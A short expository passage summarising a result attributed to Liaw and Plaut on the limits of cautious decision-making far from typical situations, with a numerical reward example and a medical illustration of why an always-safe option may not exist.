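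Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution has limits when every situation is far from the typical one. Suppose there are 1,000 steps, each at a distance of 1,000 from the typical situation, and the reward can change by 1 per unit of distance. Acting might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. Trying once could lose 999, while never trying could forgo 1,000 in total. No algorithm does well in both cases. The model also requires an option that is always safe, and withholding treatment is not safe for a patient with very low blood pressure.
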